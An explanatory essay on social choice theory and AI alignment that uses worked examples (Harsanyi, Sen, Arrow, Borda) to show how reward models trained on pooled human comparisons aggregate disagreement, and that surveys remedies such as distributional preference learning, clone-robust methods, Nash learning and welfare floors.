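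### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

John Harsanyi, another economist, gave a famous argument in 1955 for adding utilities up. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use his theorem to justify a utilitarian target for AI systems. It has three premises. Each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, society's preferences satisfy them too, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is indifferent. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to choices:

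W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is the weight on it. If society must also prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, one can choose weights that are all positive.

A case with two people shows why the sum appears. Suppose one outcome gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, a second gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and a third gives each of them 0.5. A fair coin toss between the first two gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. Both are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and the third outcome, so society must be indifferent as well. Society also follows expected utility, so it values the coin toss at the average of its values for the first two outcomes. The third outcome must therefore have that average value. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) fits all of them.

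The example also shows what people might dislike about the theorem. A society that valued equality could multiply Ann's and Ben's utilities instead of adding them. The equal outcome would then have a value of 0.25 and both unequal outcomes a value of 0, so the society would prefer the equal outcome to the coin toss. Harsanyi's premises forbid this preference because neither Ann nor Ben prefers either option to the other. One can reasonably reply that society should care about equality even when no individual's prospects are at stake, or that it should sometimes prefer a fair lottery to giving something directly to one person.

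Sen has a related objection to maximising total utility. A person with a disability may get less enjoyment than others from the same income. A policy that maximised total utility would tend to give that person less income, although many people would think they had a claim to more. Comparing utilities allows other rules that account for inequality, but Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even rules based on comparable levels and differences of utility must ignore a range of distributional issues.

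Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. These can't be separated from the scales, because doubling a person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the sum unchanged. "Everyone gets equal weight" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes Harsanyi's results as single-profile, meaning they concern one fixed set of individual preferences. The theorem therefore doesn't require society to keep the same weights if those preferences change. Wojtowicz and colleagues take the weights as given and show how to calculate the best system for those weights.

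### Does the sum measure welfare?

Sen and Harsanyi disagreed about whether a sum of this kind measures how well people's lives go. The utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles. Suppose one of the 51 readers in Profile 1 is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. If A has a utility of 1 and C has 0, B has 0.9. B gets the same utility whether the reader thinks it is almost as good as A or thinks it is much worse but is very reluctant to risk getting C.

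Sen objected that Harsanyi hadn't shown that such numbers measure well-being. If this reader's well-being were the square of their utility, B would give them a well-being of 0.81 rather than 0.9, but their choices between gambles would be the same. One policy could then have the higher total utility and another the higher total well-being. Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it established utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that he thought one of Harsanyi's two main theorems concerned utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense" and that the other, more informative one was "primarily a representation theorem".

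Greaves (2016) defends Harsanyi in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. She argues that the term "well-being" is too imprecise to pick out a single quantity, so there is no further question of whether utility measures it. People can say that one life goes better than another, but the ordinary idea of well-being may not settle whether B provides 0.9 or 0.81 of the benefit of A. If it doesn't, no one could coherently ask Harsanyi to do more than he did.

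Sen's criticism also depends on the claim that expected-utility theory supports only an ordering, while utilitarianism needs amounts. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think the reply succeeds on normative grounds.

If Greaves is right, someone designing an AI system could treat a reader's 0.9 as a measure of that reader's well-being, but would still have to decide how many units of one reader's well-being equal a unit of another's.

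### How to choose the scales

One common method is to give everyone an equal range. Each person's favourite option gets 1, their least favourite gets 0, and the others keep their relative positions. Another method is to give everyone equal variance, which means rescaling each person's utilities so that they have the same average and the same spread around it. Applying these methods to Profile 2 changes the result:

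| Profile 2 | A: blunt | B: softened | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings as given | 0.902 | 0.541 | A |
| Equal range | 0.51 | 0.541 | B |
| Equal variance (average 0, variance 1) | 0.12 | 0.30 | B |

A wins on the original ratings because the 49 don't mind it much. Their ratings run only from 0.8 to 1, and both methods stretch that small difference until it counts about as much as the large differences in the 51's ratings.

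Equal range assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst options. This may be a sensible way to give people an equal voice, especially if developers can't tell how strongly anyone feels or suspect people of exaggerating. The assumption is less plausible if one person's savings depend on the answer and nobody else is affected. Equal variance assumes that people have the same amount at stake across the whole set of options, so it also depends on where each person places the middle options.

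The two methods can disagree. Suppose the 51 rate B at 0.02 instead of 0.1. A then wins under equal range, by 0.51 to about 0.50, but B still wins under equal variance. The ratings of the 51 are now bunched at the two ends of the scale, so their variance is larger and equal variance shrinks them more. People who have one favourite and dislike everything else thus lose influence to people with more evenly spaced ratings, and it isn't obvious why they should.

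Both methods also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds an answer D, which insults the user, and all 100 readers rate it 0. Under equal range, the 49 now have D at the bottom of their scale, so their rating for A stays at 0.8, and A wins again by 0.902 to 0.541. Equal variance also switches from B to A. Adding an answer that nobody wants has changed the winner from one serious answer to another, which is the sort of influence Arrow's last condition was meant to prevent. A fixed range of imaginable answers would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the range.

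A statistical model can set the scale for each person's preferences without anyone discussing whether that scale is fair. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which more consistent choices imply larger differences in utility. If a reader picks B over A 90% of the time, the model assigns a utility difference of about 2.2. If another reader picks B 60% of the time, the difference is about 0.4. A developer who adds these utilities with equal weights therefore counts the first reader more than five times as much on this question. That is reasonable if people choose more consistently when they feel more strongly, but the first reader may only have been paying closer attention.

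Some people refuse to put certain values on a scale. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may ever pollute beyond some limit and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. Treating both values as infinitely strong makes their sum meaningless, and even one infinite value would outweigh every finite one. Equal range avoids both problems by giving each person the same finite range, but it misrepresents what these people believe.

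### Should unanimous agreement always decide?

Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems both require society to respect unanimity in some form. Arrow thought this requirement was hard to dispute unless one wanted to deny people whatever they want. There are two reasons to doubt it, both especially relevant when people judge what an AI should say to someone else.

One difficulty is that people have preferences about other people's affairs. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls these nosy preferences and gives Sen's 1970 example. Prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each decides for himself whether to read the book, Lewd will and Prude won't, though both would prefer the reverse. Sen proved that no rule can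 always respect unanimous preferences and also give each person the final say over even one private matter. The 100 readers' preferences about the user's answer are nosy in this sense, although not necessarily objectionable. Even if they all agreed that she should get a blunt verdict, she could still have a good claim to decide how to hear it.

The other reason is that people may agree on an act only because their differences in values and beliefs cancel out. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Suppose one reader wants the user to drop her business plan and another wants her to go ahead. The first believes a blunt verdict has an 80% chance of making her drop it. The second expects it to make her more determined, with only a 20% chance that she will drop it. Both think she is 50% likely to drop it after a softened verdict. If each reader gets a utility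 of 1 from the result they want and 0 from the other, each expects 0.8 from the blunt verdict and 0.5 from the softened one, so both prefer the blunt verdict.

Now suppose both readers agree on the chance, p, that the blunt verdict makes the user drop the plan. The first reader expects a value of p and the second expects 1 − p, so their average is 0.5 whatever p is. The softened verdict also averages 0.5. If the blunt verdict hurts the user's feelings even slightly, the softened one is better overall, although both readers voted against it.

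Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem by using gambles whose odds everyone accepts, but an AI system usually can't do that. One response is to combine people's beliefs and values separately, and to respect agreement about an act only when people share the beliefs behind it. Developers would then have to ask people what they expect to happen as well as which answer they prefer, and decide whose expectations to use. That gives developers considerable power to overrule what everyone says they want. In this example they could at least investigate how the user would react, since the two readers can't both be right about it. If evidence showed that a blunt verdict had an 80% chance of making her drop the plan, the second reader would switch to the softened one and the readers would no longer agree.

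## Which rule do current training methods apply when people disagree?

Developers who train a reward model on human comparisons usually pool the comparisons and fit one score to each answer. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone's choices come from the same scores, apart from random error. When people really disagree, no such scores exist, and developers who fit the model anyway settle the disagreement by a rule they may never have discussed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify this rule as a version of the Borda count, which scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

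### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

The proof is short but needs some idealisation. Suppose the developer knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, gives every pair equal weight, and can assign any score to any answer. Write P(x, y) for the share who prefer x to y, r(x) for the score of x, and σ(t) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−t). The fit chooses the scores that minimise the loss

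L = −Σ P(x, y) × ln σ(r(x) − r(y))

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For the score of x this means

Σ [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y)] = 0

where the sum now runs over the rivals y of x. The first term is the share of people the model predicts will prefer x to y, and the second is the share who actually do. The model can be wrong about particular pairs, but for each answer its average prediction must equal the true average, which is the Borda score.

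The last step is to show that a higher fitted score goes with a higher Borda score. If x has a higher fitted score than y, the model predicts that x beats y more than half the time and does better than y against each of the remaining answers. The average prediction for x is therefore higher than for y. These averages equal the Borda scores, so x also has the higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

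In the running case, 51 people rank the blunt answer A over the softened answer B over the encouraging answer C, and 49 rank B over C over A. A beats each rival by 51 to 49, so its Borda score is 0.51. B gets 49% against A and 100% against C, which averages 0.745. C gets 49% and 0%, which averages 0.245. B therefore wins, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. Solving the equations gives fitted scores of about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C, which imply these predictions:

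| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 51% | 33% |
| A preferred to C | 51% | 69% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

All three predicted shares are far from the actual shares, but the average for each answer is correct. No set of scores could match all three shares, because A is almost level with both B and C while B is far ahead of C.

If the developer had sampled only A and B, A would have won by 51 to 49. Including C changes the result because B beats C by a wider margin than A does. The answer the model learns to prefer can therefore depend on which other answers people saw.

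The next stage of training can turn a modest difference in scores into a near certainty. Under the usual objective, the best achievable model produces each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(k × score)

where k is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. Suppose the original model gives the three answers equally often. With k equal to 1, the trained model gives B 58% of the time. With k equal to 5, it gives B 97% of the time, though the readers were almost evenly split between B and A. If the developer had compared only A and B, the model with k equal to 5 would have given A 55% of the time.

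Halpern and colleagues report that, before fitting a reward model, many prominent projects replace a split among raters with the majority's choice and treat the minority as noise. This changes the rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so the same 100 readers' preferences would now produce a model that favours A.

A real reward model doesn't exactly meet the conditions of the proof, because it is trained on a small sample of comparisons and has to score answers to requests that nobody has rated. The fitted model approximates the rule that the theorem describes, and departures from the theorem's conditions cause further problems.

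### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more general account of why pooled comparisons conflict. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the day of the week, a momentary lapse of judgement, and the instruction the rater was following. The model has to give each answer one score regardless of this context, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it combines the different contexts by Borda score.

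Their main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they like being told about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, losing 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Giving the information has an average benefit of 1.2 units per user (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but only 20% of comparisons favour it, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out.

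Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is the average, across people, of the answer's percentile among the available options. Borda count therefore replaces each person's utility with a position in that person's own ranking. A student who can't afford college without a grant counts no more than one who would rather read about dormitories. This is a loss when a minority has a great deal at stake, but it also protects against catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

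They tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves isn't told which instruction the raters followed. The researchers gave their models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply above the safe one. The model trained only on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time, the one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. But the harmlessness model didn't work as a general judge, because it picked the more helpful of two ordinary replies only about half the time.

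Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. The developer can then rank answers by a score near the bottom of the distribution, which penalises answers that do well by one standard and badly by another. With this ranking, the better of two versions trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. The improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking, because when answers were ranked by average score, both versions preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did (30.5% and 32.1% of the time). The experiment tested reward models rather than finished chatbots, and used jailbreaks from 2023, so it gives stronger evidence for the diagnosis than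 for the remedy as a defence today.

### Near-copies and unanimous preferences

Since Borda scores depend on which answers people compare, adding a paraphrase of one answer can change the winner. Suppose the split is 70 to 30 instead of 51 to 49. A scores 0.70, B scores 0.65 and C scores 0.15, so A wins. Then the developer adds a reworded version of C, and readers choose between the two versions at random. A still scores 0.70, but everyone prefers B to both versions of C, so B's score rises to 0.77 (the average of 0.3, 1 and 1). B now wins, even though nobody's opinion has changed and nobody ranked either version of C first.

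*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the standard method has this weakness in general. The weakness matters because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of copies in the data depends more on the model that wrote them than on what people want. The paper's remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others. If the two versions of C share the weight that C had alone, B's score returns to 0.65 and A wins again.

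The remedy needs a measure of how similar two answers are, usually the distance between points that represent them. Its guarantee also assumes that people's preferences change only slightly when an answer moves a short distance. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but can reverse what readers think of it, so the assumption holds only if the measure places such sentences far apart.

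A different fault appears when the model can't score each answer independently. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score affects others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Halpern and colleagues set out the proof.

A small example shows how this happens. Four answers differ in clarity and bluntness:

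| Answer | Clarity | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.1 | 0 |
| Y | −1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 6 |

Of 100 readers, 70 rate an answer by adding its clarity to its bluntness, and 30 rate it by subtracting bluntness from clarity. Everyone prefers answer X to answer W because X is clearer. In each of the other five pairs, the blunter answer wins 70 to 30. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives bluntness a weight of about 0.18 and clarity a weight of about −0.20. The model therefore ranks W above X, even though every reader prefers X.

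The cause is answer Y, which beats W as often as Z does, but with 2 points of bluntness instead of 6. The only other feature the model can use to fit this result is Y's lack of clarity, so it treats clarity as something people dislike. The tiny difference between X and W contributes too little to the loss to correct this.

Ge and colleagues proved that the problem can arise for a broad class of loss functions, and Halpern and colleagues say that later work extended the result to richer models. The proofs show that bad cases exist but don't establish how often they occur in practice. A large reward model can learn new features during training, which gives it more freedom than the two weights above. Still, every standard voting rule and the idealised Bradley–Terry fit respect unanimity, so developers can't assume that a trained reward model has the properties of the rule it approximates.

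### How much welfare a rule can lose

Suppose the aim is to give people the highest average utility. The same rankings can hide different strengths of feeling, as the two sets of ratings for A, B and C showed, so error-free comparisons can't always identify the best answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a more favourable case, in which each person follows a separate Bradley–Terry model. With utilities between 0 and 1, the chance that a person prefers x to y is

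σ(β × (utility of x − utility of y))

where β measures how reliably people pick the option they like more. If a person would choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.60.

Under this assumption, how often people make mistakes indicates how strongly they feel. When the 51 found B almost as good as A (0.9 against 1), they would often pick B by mistake, and only about 32% of all comparisons between A and B would favour A. When they found B much worse (0.1 against 1), they would rarely make that mistake, and about 64% would favour A. The pooled comparisons would therefore favour the answer with the higher average in both cases, even though the readers' rankings are the same.

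The information is still incomplete, because the logistic curve flattens out. Suppose 19% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, while the other 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. If β is 4.60, comparisons between A and B split almost exactly evenly. A has an average utility of 0.19 and B only 0.08, but if each person supplies one comparison, the data look the same as they would if everybody were indifferent.

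Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility they might have had. When each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

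(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.60. The Borda rule's guarantee is worse than this, but never worse than its square, or about 5.5 for the same β. As β grows, the best possible distortion approaches β/2 and the distortion of the Borda rule is at least about β, so the average utility that the Borda rule can guarantee is at most about half of what the best rule can. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as ordinary training from human feedback in this analysis.

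These figures leave out the penalty for drifting from the original model, and including it makes the worst case much worse. In the proof, most people like answer c best, like answer a slightly and dislike answer b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. Because of the minority, b loses to c slightly less often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. The original model hardly ever produces c, and the penalty stops training from changing that. This leaves a and b, and the trained model produces the higher-scoring b, which almost nobody wants. Distortion in such cases grows exponentially with β.

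This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model tends to give. In the basic method of training from human feedback, people compare the model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues say they don't know how bad the distortion gets when the two match, so the exponential result is mainly a warning about reusing comparisons collected from other models.

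The bounds without the penalty also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare anonymous chatbots, because the leaderboard fits the same kind of score. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that it shows users new and highly ranked models more often than others, because the distortion of the Bradley–Terry fit can be unlimited when the two options in a comparison are not drawn independently.

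### Treating the comparisons as a game

One proposed fix skips the score and uses the share of people who prefer one answer to the other in each pair. It treats the choice as a game in which two players each name an answer, and the player whose answer more people prefer wins an amount equal to the margin. Players may choose at random, with any probabilities they like. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. If one answer beats every rival, the lottery always gives that answer. If three answers form a majority cycle with equal margins, it gives each of them one third of the time.

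Nash learning from human feedback applies this to whole language models. Developers train a model to produce answers that people would prefer to any rival model's, typically by having it compete with versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion, about 2.34 in the example above, with or without the penalty for drifting.

The argument has two steps. First, the trained model doesn't lose to any rival that stays equally close to the original model, so people prefer its answers at least half the time, even against the rival with the highest average utility. Second, the chance of winning a comparison lies between two straight lines in the utilities, so a model that wins half the time can't have a much lower average utility than its opponent. The ratio of the lines' slopes gives the limit. The Borda proof has to use the lines twice, so its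 bound is the square of that ratio.

Nash learning also has drawbacks. The developer needs a model that predicts people's choices for every pair of answers, and training pits models against each other instead of maximizing a score. When preferences form a cycle, two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. In the running case, if the readers choose without error, the lottery always gives A because A beats each rival by 51 to 49, even though 49 people like A least and nobody ranks B last. The guarantee covers only the average over everyone, so a group could still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers guarantees for groups.

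### Protecting the people who do worst

A developer could try to help whoever does worst instead of raising the average. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that sort people into clusters with similar preferences, learn a reward model for each cluster, and maximise the lowest cluster's reward. One of these methods is MaxMin-RLHF, by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a more flexible version, in which the developer sets a minimum level of welfare for each person or group and maximises average welfare among the models that keep everyone above their minimum. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

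In the second set of ratings (Profile 2), where A has the highest average, the 49 rate A at 0.8 and B at 1. Guaranteeing them an expected rating of 0.9 would require giving B half the time. The 49 would gain 0.1 each, the 51 would lose 0.45 each, and the average would fall from 0.902 to about 0.72. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum of 0.8 would not lower the average, since A already meets it.

All versions require a way to measure different people's utilities on a common scale, which preference comparisons alone don't provide. They also require a record of which comparisons came from the same person or group, which pooling normally discards. Protecting clusters depends on finding the right ones. If a cluster of "people who like frank answers" contains a few people whom frankness harms, raising the cluster's average may not help them.

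### Asking each person twice

Some of the information that pooling discards can be kept with little extra work. Suppose readers choose between a blunt and a softened verdict on a business plan, and the result is an even split. Everyone may be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may strongly prefer bluntness and half softness. One answer per person isn't enough to tell these cases apart. If each reader also chooses between verdicts on a second plan, about half of the indifferent readers will switch styles, while readers with strong preferences will nearly always choose the same style twice.

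Halpern and colleagues describe two papers that build on this idea. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how many people have each set of preferences. A developer could then use any rule, including ones that favour answers most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Another paper reports similar results when people choose the best of three options. Researchers have also tried using response times, because people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly.

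These results assume that preferences depend in a simple way on a known set of features, and that people's preferences stay the same across questions. The second comparison also helps only if the rule uses the fact that both came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that more comparisons per person don't improve the worst-case performance of the Borda rule or maximal lotteries. So collecting more data and pooling it as before wouldn't remove the problem.

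### Rules that resist misreporting

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, because doing so can sometimes get them a better result. In the running case, the 51 people who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. B would then score 0.49 and C 0.50, and A would win with 0.51. At least 48 of the 51 would have to do this, so they would need to coordinate unless the contest were closer.

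Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is strategyproof in a special case, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. The proof assumes that raters choose without error, that each question offers two options, and that the trained model gets the same mix of questions as the raters did. The model then reproduces the raters' votes in proportion, on average. If 51% chose the blunt answer, it gives the blunt answer about 51% of the time, so a rater who votes for the option she likes less only makes that option more likely. This result is consistent with the Borda example because there the highest-scoring answer wins outright. The case for honest reporting weakens when developers train a model hard toward the top score.

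A random dictatorship picks one person at random and does what that person wants. This makes it strategyproof in general, meaning that nobody gains by misstating their wishes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the results of such a lottery, exactly or as closely as desired, by varying its answers at random.

But a random dictatorship misses compromises. In the first set of ratings (Profile 1), always giving B yields an average rating of 0.949. A random dictatorship gives A 51% of the time, which lowers the average to about 0.725. The loss has no upper limit in principle, and is largest when a few people have a great deal at stake and many others slightly prefer the opposite.

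### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several of these rules on real data in August 2026. In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should get a transplant, based on five facts such as years of waiting and years of life gained. Volunteers and others connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose which organisation should receive donated food. People in the Moral Machine project decided which group of characters an out-of-control car should spare. In the Community Alignment dataset, people from five countries compared chatbot answers, which the researchers reduced to 15 features.

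The researchers estimated each person's preferences from their choices, then computed the welfare that each rule would give that person, compared with choosing at random. The rules were maximising average welfare, ordinary pooled training, a random dictatorship, and several versions with floors.

| Data | Choices per person | Accuracy of the preference estimates | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
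|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 57 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 45 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The last column compares average welfare with the best achievable. The losses were smaller where the majorities were larger, and none came near the worst case, where the loss is unlimited. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training coincides with a random dictatorship if raters choose without error and each person is equally likely to label any question, so under those conditions it would lose the same share of welfare.

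Among the 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, some were worse off under pooled training, the random dictatorship and the rule that maximises average welfare than they would have been with random choices. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. When people's choices were nearly free of error, individual welfare varied least under the random dictatorship in all four datasets, followed by pooled training, where it varied much more.

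The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable. The researchers held back some of each person's choices, and accuracy is the share of these that the estimates predicted correctly. For trolley problems it was 60.1%, when guessing would achieve 50%, so the estimates are a weak guide to what a given person wants and to how much welfare that person would lose. The food choices were easier to predict, but the data come from only 19 people.

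Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that most of the welfare loss from the floors came from a few people whose preferences clashed with everyone else's. To check how precisely they could measure one person's effect on another, they split each person's choices in half and compared the two sets of estimates. The correlation was 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.39 for chatbot answers and 0.08 for trolley problems, so outside the kidney data it is hard to be sure which people were responsible. All the welfare figures also depend on the assumption that a person who chooses more consistently has more at stake.

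### The case for pooling

Pooling is simple, works with anonymous data and would do little harm if most disagreement were noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, pooled scores rank answers by average utility if each person's utility for an answer differs from the average only by a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. This would hold, for example, if raters shared the same standards but varied in how carefully they read.

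The condition fails when some answers divide people more than other answers do. For instance, telling students about the Pell Grant helps some of them a lot and slightly harms others, while most advice about application deadlines affects everyone in much the same way.

In the kidney data, 23% of the comparisons repeated a question that the same person had already answered, and people changed their answer 6.9% of the time, which is a direct measure of noise. Most of them agreed about which facts should count in a patient's favour and disagreed only about how much, as did the people who distributed food, so pooling may not do much harm in these two domains. For trolley problems and chatbot answers, many people disliked features that others liked, and more careful raters wouldn't remove that disagreement.

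The results for helpful and harmless replies are less definite. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than from hidden context. For helpfulness alone, the share was 89% under one version of their model and 63% under the other. When they combined the helpfulness and harmlessness instructions, the estimates fell to 53% and 41%. Mixing standards clearly adds hidden context, but the gap between the two versions makes it hard to say how much disagreement remains when everyone follows the same instruction.

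Pooling also has a defence that doesn't depend on noise. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrow majority. In the running case, it picks B, which everyone ranks first or second, while a maximal lottery picks A, the last choice of 49 people. If the 51 find B nearly as good as A, B also has much higher average utility. An assistant that serves millions of people might reasonably favour answers that few people object to.

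The usual objection is that such a rule rewards blandness. An answer that nobody minds can beat one that many people love and some dislike. B's softened verdict may be a good compromise, or it may be so vague that the user misses the warning about her savings. A ranking of three answers doesn't show which of these the readers thought it was when they put B first or second.

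## Should people be asked for their values rather than for choices between answers?

A developer who wants to know what readers liked about the softened verdict could ask them. She could also skip the rankings, ask people what an assistant should care about when it judges someone's work, and train the model on their answers. Several groups have tried versions of this since 2023.

### What reasons add to a ranking

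In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that values are closer than preferences to what people care about, because a preference depends on how well someone understands the options. A reader who ranks the softened verdict first might prefer a fourth answer, such as a frank list of the plan's weaknesses with a way to fix each one. Ranking three answers can't reveal this, but the reader can say "tell her what she could still change". That advice also applies to a student's essay or a job application, even if nobody has compared answers for those cases.

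People can also debate each other's reasons. Edelman and colleagues imagine one group that defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another that wants limits on harmful speech because it puts dignity and safety first. The two groups can challenge and refine each other's reasons. If they gave only rankings, their dispute would look like a difference in taste.

Edelman and colleagues add that nobody can choose good comparisons without some idea of the values behind them. A researcher might test whether a person values integrity by asking them to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but she would think of that question only if she already knew what integrity involves.

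Another argument is that outsiders can read and debate written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts this with training on crowdworkers' choices, which are much harder for the public to interpret.

### One word, several meanings

The main argument against asking people for their values is that they may agree on a word but disagree about what to do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found evidence of this in PRISM, an existing survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers were asked to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should always behave. A researcher coded the replies against a list of values. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

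Most people who wanted truthfulness only used words such as "accurate" or "factual", but those who said more meant different things by it. Some wanted to hear every side and make up their own minds. Others wanted claims that experts agree on, and a few wanted the AI to say things that are unpopular or politically incorrect. On questions where most experts disagree with much of the public, these people would want different answers, even though they could all vote for "be truthful". Similarly, 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, but some had a "woke" bias in mind and others a Eurocentric one.

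People also disagreed about whether the AI should seem human, with 131 in favour, 76 against and 22 with mixed feelings. On safety restrictions, 106 were in favour, 38 were against and 18 had mixed feelings. Many attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user requests it. People can't express a condition like that by choosing between two answers, so this finding supports asking them in words.

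The replies averaged 40 words, and people who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two human coders agreed only moderately on which values a reply contained (kappa 0.49), so the smaller percentages are rough. The finding that people meant different things by truthfulness is more reliable because it comes from what they wrote.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 conversations in which survey participants had chosen between chatbot answers. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most errors. A developer who looked only at choices might conclude that those users didn't mind errors, when they probably hadn't noticed them. Two cases are weak evidence, but they show how a stated value could correct a misleading choice.

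### Agreement on the reasons and disagreement on the act

Voting on values can go wrong even when everyone means the same thing by them. Suppose three people accept the rule that a blunt verdict is right only if the user wants frankness and the verdict will not seriously harm her, and that it is right whenever both conditions hold. They disagree about the conditions:

| | She wants frankness | It will not seriously harm her | A blunt verdict is right |
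|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each person's judgements are consistent, but the majority's are not. Under the shared rule, a blunt verdict is right if every condition holds. Two out of three people accept each condition, yet two out of three reject the blunt verdict. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described the same pattern in courts, where a panel of judges may have to decide whether a valid contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable.

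A developer who asks these three people about the conditions and then applies their rule will build a blunt assistant, while a developer who asks them to choose between answers will build one that avoids bluntness. Both have measured the same opinions correctly. Asking for reasons can therefore reverse the result as well as add detail.

In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered rules that take each person's yes-or-no judgements on connected propositions and return judgements for the group. They asked for a rule that meets four requirements:

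- It works for any consistent judgements that people happen to hold.
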